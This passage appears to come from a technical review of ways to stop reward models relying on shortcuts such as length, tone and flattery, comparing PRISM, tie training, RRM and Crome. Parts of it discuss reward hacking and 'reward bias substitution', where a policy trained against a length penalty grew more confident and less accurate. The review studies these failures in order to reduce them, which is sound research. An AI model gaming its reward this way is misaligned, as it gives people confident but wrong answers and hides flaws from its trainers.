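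PRISM's reported average is also inconsistent with the rest of its row. The paper gives its accuracy as 70.6% on chat, 70.8% on maths, 57.0% on code and 94.1% on safety, which averages 73.1%. The three difficulty levels average 71.3%. Both averages should equal the reported 71.0%, as they do for Skywork and URM apart from rounding, so at least one figure must be wrong. PRISM leads Skywork by 0.9 points on the reported average, 1.2 on the average across difficulty levels and 3.0 on the average across subjects.

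### Correlations near zero

Ye and colleagues also measured how strongly rewards on RM-Bench correlate with length, tone and flattery. Rewards from a Bradley-Terry model based on Llama-3.1 8B correlated strongly with length, and more weakly but not negligibly with tone and flattery. For PRISM, all three correlations were close to zero. RM-Bench was not part of the training data, so the penalty's effect carries over to new responses.

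Near-zero correlation with length is the right target on this benchmark, since correct and incorrect answers appear in the same styles. But it is hard to reconcile with PRISM's results on the hard split, where the model still tends to favour the more elaborate of two answers to the same question, which is usually the longer one. Something must offset this preference in the pooled correlation, and a likely candidate is that PRISM gives lower rewards overall to questions with long answers. The example with factual and essay questions shows how this could happen. Correlations within each prompt would test this, but the paper reports only one correlation for each shortcut.

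Other methods have reduced the correlation without penalising it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a reward model that receives no information about shortcuts during training. On RM-Bench, its correlation with length was 0.123, compared with 0.488 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. It also outperformed its baselines on the hard split.

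### Effects on policies

The paper's policy experiments used Gemma-2-9b-it, a 9-billion-parameter language model, and prompts from UltraFeedback. In one experiment, the policy wrote eight responses to each prompt and the reward model picked the best. In the other, the reward model labelled the policy's responses and DPO trained the policy on those labels. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a policy's answers beat GPT-4's, the policies that used PRISM had higher win rates than those that used a Bradley-Terry model or the debiased reward models ODIN and RRM. The PRISM policies also had higher win rates after correcting for length, and their answers were of moderate length.

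These results come from fairly mild optimisation, though. Picking the best of eight responses moves the policy's distribution by a KL divergence of at most ln 8 − 7/8 ≈ 1.2, and reinforcement learning can move it much further. About 43% of the reward model's training pairs also came from UltraFeedback, so its training data probably included many of the prompts in these experiments.

Ye and colleagues say that PRISM makes policies rely less on shortcuts, but length is the only shortcut they measured in the policies' answers. They did not check whether the answers became less flattering or whether the policies had learned some other way to raise their reward.

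Lamparth and colleagues show why the last possibility matters. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. As they increased the penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens and accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither. The pressure to write long answers had become pressure to sound confident, which they call *reward bias substitution*.

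For example, suppose that length and expressed confidence are normally distributed in the original policy's responses, each with variance 1, and have correlation ρ. If the reward is length plus half of confidence and β is 1, the ideal policy raises average confidence by ρ + 0.5. Removing length from the reward changes this increase to 0.5. If long answers contain more hedging, so that ρ is −0.5, average confidence does not change before the correction but rises by half a standard deviation after it. If ρ is +0.5, the correction halves the increase, from 1 to 0.5.

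The outcome therefore depends on the policy's own responses, which a benchmark of fixed pairs does not contain. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and benchmark data, but different starting policies. The correction fully succeeds in the first case. In the second, it improves the true reward but strengthens a different bias. In the third, it strengthens a different bias and makes the policy worse. In the fourth, it removes so much that the policy gets worse without any new bias. No score computed from the benchmark data can distinguish these cases, even if it uses the true reward. Such scores include accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench, and the correlations that Ye and colleagues report.

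PRISM is less exposed to this problem than a correction for length alone, since it penalises several shortcuts. But such a correction still needs testing on the policy's responses, and biases it does not penalise can still grow. PRISM does not penalise expressed confidence, for example, although Fein and colleagues found a bias towards it in leading reward models. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model with at least two starting policies and reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. None of the 30 studies they surveyed reported enough to show that a correction had removed one bias without strengthening another.

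### Missing comparisons

The PRISM paper has no *ablation*, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. Training with the correlation penalty alone would be especially informative, because the kernel term changes a pair's gradient so little. So would leaving out the attributes that GPT-4o rates. The paper doesn't compare PRISM with IRM either, although its introduction names IRM as one of the standard methods for classification. (The datasets' eight sources could have served as environments.)

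It also reports no error bars, on the grounds that the method is deterministic. The formula for the loss is deterministic, but training a neural network usually involves a random order of examples, and GPT-4o can give the same response different ratings. Without repeated runs, readers can't tell whether a lead of 0.8 or 0.9 points would recur. No independent replication seems to have been published.

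*Patterning in Practice* (2026) includes the kind of control that would help. Its method reduces bias by giving training pairs different weights, and these were somewhat lower for pairs in which the chosen response was longer (a correlation of −0.23). To find out whether length explained the results, the researchers trained another reward model with weights that depended only on the difference in length. This alone raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard split. Unlike PRISM's kernel, this weighting distinguishes pairs in which people chose the longer response from those in which they chose the shorter one, and it requires only a word count.

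## Can extra training pairs teach invariance instead?

Trainers can also keep the loss unchanged and add training pairs that a shortcut does not help the model rank. If the transformation group is known, they can do this by adding transformed copies of every example. With preference data, they can use a looser version by adding *ties*, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in length, tone or something else that should not matter. Ties have worked well on small artificial tasks, and related pairs have improved reward models trained on real preferences. The main difficulty is finding responses that really are equally good.

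### Why a tie pushes the margin to zero

Suppose a trainer includes the same tie twice, once with each response as the winner. If m is the difference between the two rewards, the average Bradley-Terry loss is

loss = −½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

The loss on a tied pair, averaged over the two possible labels, is 0.69 when the reward margin m is 0 and 1.13 when it is 2. Widening the margin raises the loss on one label more than it lowers the loss on the other, so the average is smallest when the two rewards are equal. For small margins it is about 0.69 + m²/8, so a tie acts like a penalty on the squared margin.

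If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the tied responses differ only in spurious ones, only the spurious weights affect m. Training on the tie therefore shrinks those weights without directly changing the weights for quality. One tie is not enough, because a model can give a longer and more formal response the same reward by offsetting a positive weight on length with a negative weight on formality. Ties that differ in many ways rule out such combinations. Picking the winner of each tie at random has the same effect on average, so the trainer can add ties to the data as ordinary pairs.

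### Where do spurious weights come from?

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, study DPO for a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features. They replace the sigmoid in the loss with a straight line, which is accurate for small margins, and solve for the final weights. With one causal feature, such as quality, and one spurious feature, such as length, the weight on length is

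θₛ = (2/β) · (μₛ − ρμ_c) / (1 − ρ²).

Here μ_c and μₛ are the average differences in quality and length between chosen and rejected responses, and ρ is the average product of the two differences, on a scale where each has a mean square of 1. Moya and colleagues call the contribution of μₛ *mean spurious bias* and that of ρ *correlation leakage*. Their theorem states that if either μₛ or ρ is non-zero, θₛ is "generically" non-zero. Even unlimited training data from the same distribution would not change this, or remove the error that results if the link between length and quality later changes.

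Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, conclude that preference training makes a model care about every feature that correlates with true value, even if the preference data contain no mistakes. The formula does not support a claim this broad. Suppose the differences in quality and length are jointly normal and people choose by quality alone. Chosen responses are then longer only to the extent that length correlates with quality, so μₛ = ρμ_c. The two contributions cancel, and θₛ is zero no matter how strong the correlation is.

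The weight on length becomes non-zero if people also respond to length, or if the model measures quality imperfectly, so that length adds information. Both conditions seem likely for real reward models. The practical conclusion may therefore be right, but length's correlation with quality is not enough to establish it.

### What the tie-training theorem guarantees

*Tie training* mixes a share α of ordinary pairs with a share 1 − α of ties. Moya and colleagues prove that this does not increase a combined measure of the spurious weights, and usually reduces it. If the spurious features vary equally in all directions, then

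size of the spurious weights with ties / size without ties ≤ αλ₀ / (αλ₀ + (1 − α)σ²),

where λ₀ is the mean square of each spurious difference in ordinary pairs and σ² is the same quantity in ties. If the two are equal, making 10% of the data ties reduces the weights by at least 10%. If σ² is five times λ₀, the reduction is at least 36% with 10% ties and 83% with 50% ties. Ties with a large spurious contrast are therefore much more useful.

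Mean bias and leakage together form a term that drives the spurious weights away from zero. The proof's stability assumption is that adding ties does not make this term larger. The assumption holds automatically when causal and spurious features are uncorrelated, and it follows from the formulas when there is only one feature of each kind. With several spurious features, a badly designed set of ties could violate it.

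Even when the assumption holds, the weight on an individual feature can grow. Suppose length and formality have a correlation of 0.8 and neither is related to quality, and a model has a weight of 1 on length and 0 on formality. Enough ties that vary only in length will reduce the weight on length to 0 and raise the weight on formality to 0.8. The combined measure falls, but formality has replaced length as the shortcut, as in the reward bias substitution that Lamparth and colleagues observed. Ties that also vary in formality would prevent this.

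### The hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues first tested ties on a small neural network that received a scrambled mixture of causal and spurious features. When they reversed the spurious correlation at test time, the network's accuracy was about 25%, and increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 ordinary pairs did not help. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70% once the training set was large enough.

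Moya and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO to choose the better of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Other details, such as the age of the building, the size of the lobby and the number of employees, did not matter, but in the training data the better hotels had newer buildings, larger lobbies and more staff. For the ties, they paired hotels of nearly equal value, gave one the most attractive irrelevant details and the other the least attractive, and picked the winner at random.

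| Training | Correlation as in training (%) | Correlation removed (%) | Correlation reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| With ties | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |

Ties raised accuracy by 22.5 points under the reversed correlation without reducing it on familiar data. Ties without a strong contrast in the irrelevant details helped less, reaching 77% accuracy under the reversed correlation, which suggests that the gain came from the contrast and not merely from extra data. The model still used the irrelevant details to some extent, though, because a model that ignored them should score about the same in all three tests.

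This test is favourable to the method because the experimenters knew the value of every hotel and could change the other details freely. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that building ties at scale is an open problem and that they still need to test the method on natural preference data.

### Choosing the most useful ties

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) ask whether a small number of well-chosen ties can provide most of the benefit. They train a model on ordinary pairs alone, use it to score a pool of candidate ties, and then train a new model on the ordinary pairs plus the highest-scoring ties.

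One score estimates each tie's *influence*, the amount by which adding it would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. Influence depends on the size of the model's margin on the tie and on whether training on the tie pushes the model in a helpful direction. A tie whose two options the model already rewards equally has no influence, and some ties increase spurious reliance. When the total weight on ties is small, choosing the ties with the largest influence is optimal. In a linear model, the predicted influences differed from the measured effects by 4.2% overall.

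Influence takes a lot of compute to calculate because it requires gradients and an estimate of the loss function's curvature. A rule that needs less compute is to pick the ties with the largest absolute margins. If the spurious differences in the pool are normally distributed and vary in the same directions as in the ordinary data, the expected influence of a tie is proportional to m·tanh(m/2), where m is its margin. A tie with a margin of 2 then has about 3.3 times the expected influence of one with a margin of 1.

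The two language-model tests used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. The first was a new version of the hotel task, so its accuracies are not comparable with the earlier ones. The second used real pairs of safe and unsafe answers, with emojis inserted so that the safe answer usually had more. Each tie compared a preferred response with a copy that had different irrelevant hotel details in the first test, or no emojis in the second.

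| Ties added | Hotels, correlation removed (%) | Hotels, reversed (%) | Emojis, correlation removed (%) | Emojis, reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 85.7 | 74.6 | 77.5 | 59.3 |
| 500 with the largest margins | 92.9 | 92.1 | 81.3 | 68.4 |
| All 2,000 | 95.8 | 95.3 | 84.0 | 75.5 |

Without ties, accuracy on hotels was 73.4% with the correlation removed and 30.5% with it reversed. The margin rule did about as well as the influence rule on hotels and better on emojis. Using all the ties lowered accuracy on familiar emoji data from 96.1% to 92.6%, but not on familiar hotel data. In a single run with a larger model, Qwen3-4B, selected ties also did better than random ones.

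A model can become more accurate without becoming less sensitive to irrelevant details. Continuing to train the existing hotel model with all the ties added raised its accuracy with the correlation removed to 86.9%. But the average squared margin on unseen ties, which should be near zero, also rose, from 27.4 to 32.8. Training a new model on the same data brought it down to 0.48.

### Pairs from real preference data

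Real preference data rarely include matched ties. RRM (robust reward model training, 2025), by Liu, Xiong and colleagues, avoids having to construct them and requires no list of shortcuts. As Moya and colleagues describe it, RRM takes two responses written for other prompts and labels them a tie for the current prompt. Neither answers the question, so a reward model should not prefer the longer or more polished one.

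The tie-training theorem does not cover such pairs, because the two responses usually differ in more than spurious features. One might be accurate and the other full of errors. If the reward model represents accuracy separately from relevance, training on the tie also reduces the weight on accuracy. A neural network might instead learn to give equal scores only when both responses are off-topic, and still score the longer of two relevant responses higher.

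Crome, the method that Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, propose, combines ties of this kind with pairs that show the reward model what should matter. It has three steps:

1. A language model lists attributes that determine the quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time. The better version becomes the chosen response.
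2. Crome places pairs of answers, including these rewrites, under unrelated questions and labels them as ties.
3. It keeps the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is uncertain or wrong, and trains on them together with the original data.

Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the rewriter. The table shows the accuracy of their Bradley-Terry models on RewardBench.

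| Base model | Training | Average (%) | Chat Hard (%) | Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Ordinary | 79.1 | 58.9 | 69.3 |
| | RRM | 83.5 | 69.2 | 73.1 |
| | Crome | 85.5 | 65.8 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 72.7 | 46.3 | 68.0 |
| | RRM | 78.2 | 59.7 | 72.4 |
| | Crome | 80.8 | 58.7 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Ordinary | 65.5 | 38.3 | 50.2 |
| | RRM | 67.0 | 49.3 | 50.1 |
| | Crome | 72.5 | 53.6 | 60.0 |

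Both methods improved the average for every base model. Crome had the best averages, but with the two larger models it was less accurate than RRM on Chat Hard, and much of its lead came from safety. A version of Crome based on Gemma-2-9B that reads both answers together beat RRM on 21 of 23 reWordBench changes, such as paraphrases and added irrelevant text. When each reward model chose the best of 32 responses, GPT-4 rated Crome's choice better in 45.5% of cases and RRM's better in 22.0%.

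Some of this advantage probably comes from Gemini's knowledge of good answers. With a weaker rewriter, Gemma-3-27B, the version that takes both answers as input had its lead over RRM fall from 5.3 points to 2.6. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than transfer the rewriter's knowledge. The ties evidently also help, since every version with ties outperformed the one with only the improved and worsened answers.

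ReCouPLe (ICLR 2026) instead uses people's written reasons for their preferences to mark the features that should count.

### What does each approach need to know?

| Approach | What the trainer must supply |
|---|---|
| MMD penalty or PRISM | A list of shortcuts and a measurement of each one for every response |
| Tie training | Pairs of equally good responses that differ in the shortcuts |
| Selective Tie Learning | A pool of such ties and a model trained on the ordinary pairs |
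| RRM | Responses to other prompts |
| Crome | A language model that can identify and rewrite the attributes that matter |
| ReCouPLe | Written reasons for preferences |

Unlike Ye and colleagues' penalty, ties can reduce reliance on shortcuts that nobody has identified, if the tied responses differ in them. But someone has to judge that the two responses are equally good, which may be harder than counting words. Selective Tie Learning gave up part of the advantage on unidentified shortcuts in its experiments, because a program made the ties by changing a known attribute.

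Ties also avoid two weaknesses of the penalties in earlier sections. A model can't satisfy a tie by shifting all its rewards for one prompt, because a tie compares two responses to the same prompt. Opposite errors also can't cancel out, because margins of 1 and −1 both increase the loss.

These papers mainly compare their methods with ordinary training, randomly chosen ties and RRM, so they do not show whether extra pairs work better than a penalty. Benchmark scores from separate papers cannot settle this either. PRISM and the version of Crome that reads both answers each averaged 87.8% on RewardBench, but they used different base models and training data.

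### Do generated pairs bring new shortcuts?

If rewriting an answer also changes something by accident, as happened in the RATE experiments, the effect on training depends on the pair's label. In a tie with a random winner, the accidental change does not predict the label, so training does not teach the model to favour it, but the model may learn to ignore something that matters. In a pair with a fixed winner, the change can become a new shortcut. For example, if Crome's rewriter makes answers clearer by making them longer, the reward model could learn to prefer longer answers.

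Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge this problem, although their theory assumes that changing a causal attribute leaves the spurious ones alone. To address it, they pair the same two answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie, which should teach the reward model to ignore the difference in length. They prefer this to paraphrasing, which can accidentally change the content. They also tried rewriting the rejected answer to match the content of the chosen one and labelling the two a tie. That version did best on reWordBench, while the version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. The results support including ties but don't show whether the rewrites introduced new shortcuts.

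Errors in judging equality can also pass a bias on to the reward model. Suppose a judge unknowingly adds 0.2 points for each extra paragraph. When this judge rates two responses as equal, the response with more paragraphs is slightly worse. Training on many such ties pushes the reward model towards the same bonus. This would improve a reward model whose bonus was 0.5 points per paragraph but harm one whose bonus was 0.1. Moya and colleagues found that small differences in quality do little damage, but the differences in their experiment were random and unrelated to the spurious features.

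Selection can make such errors more common. Choosing ties with the largest margins, or keeping the pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong, favours examples where the model's prediction differs from the assigned label. These examples are the most useful if the label is right, but if the rewriter or judge made a mistake, the prediction may be correct, and selection will then favour mislabelled pairs. The hotel and emoji tests could not reveal this problem, because a program constructed every tie and guaranteed that its two responses were equally good.
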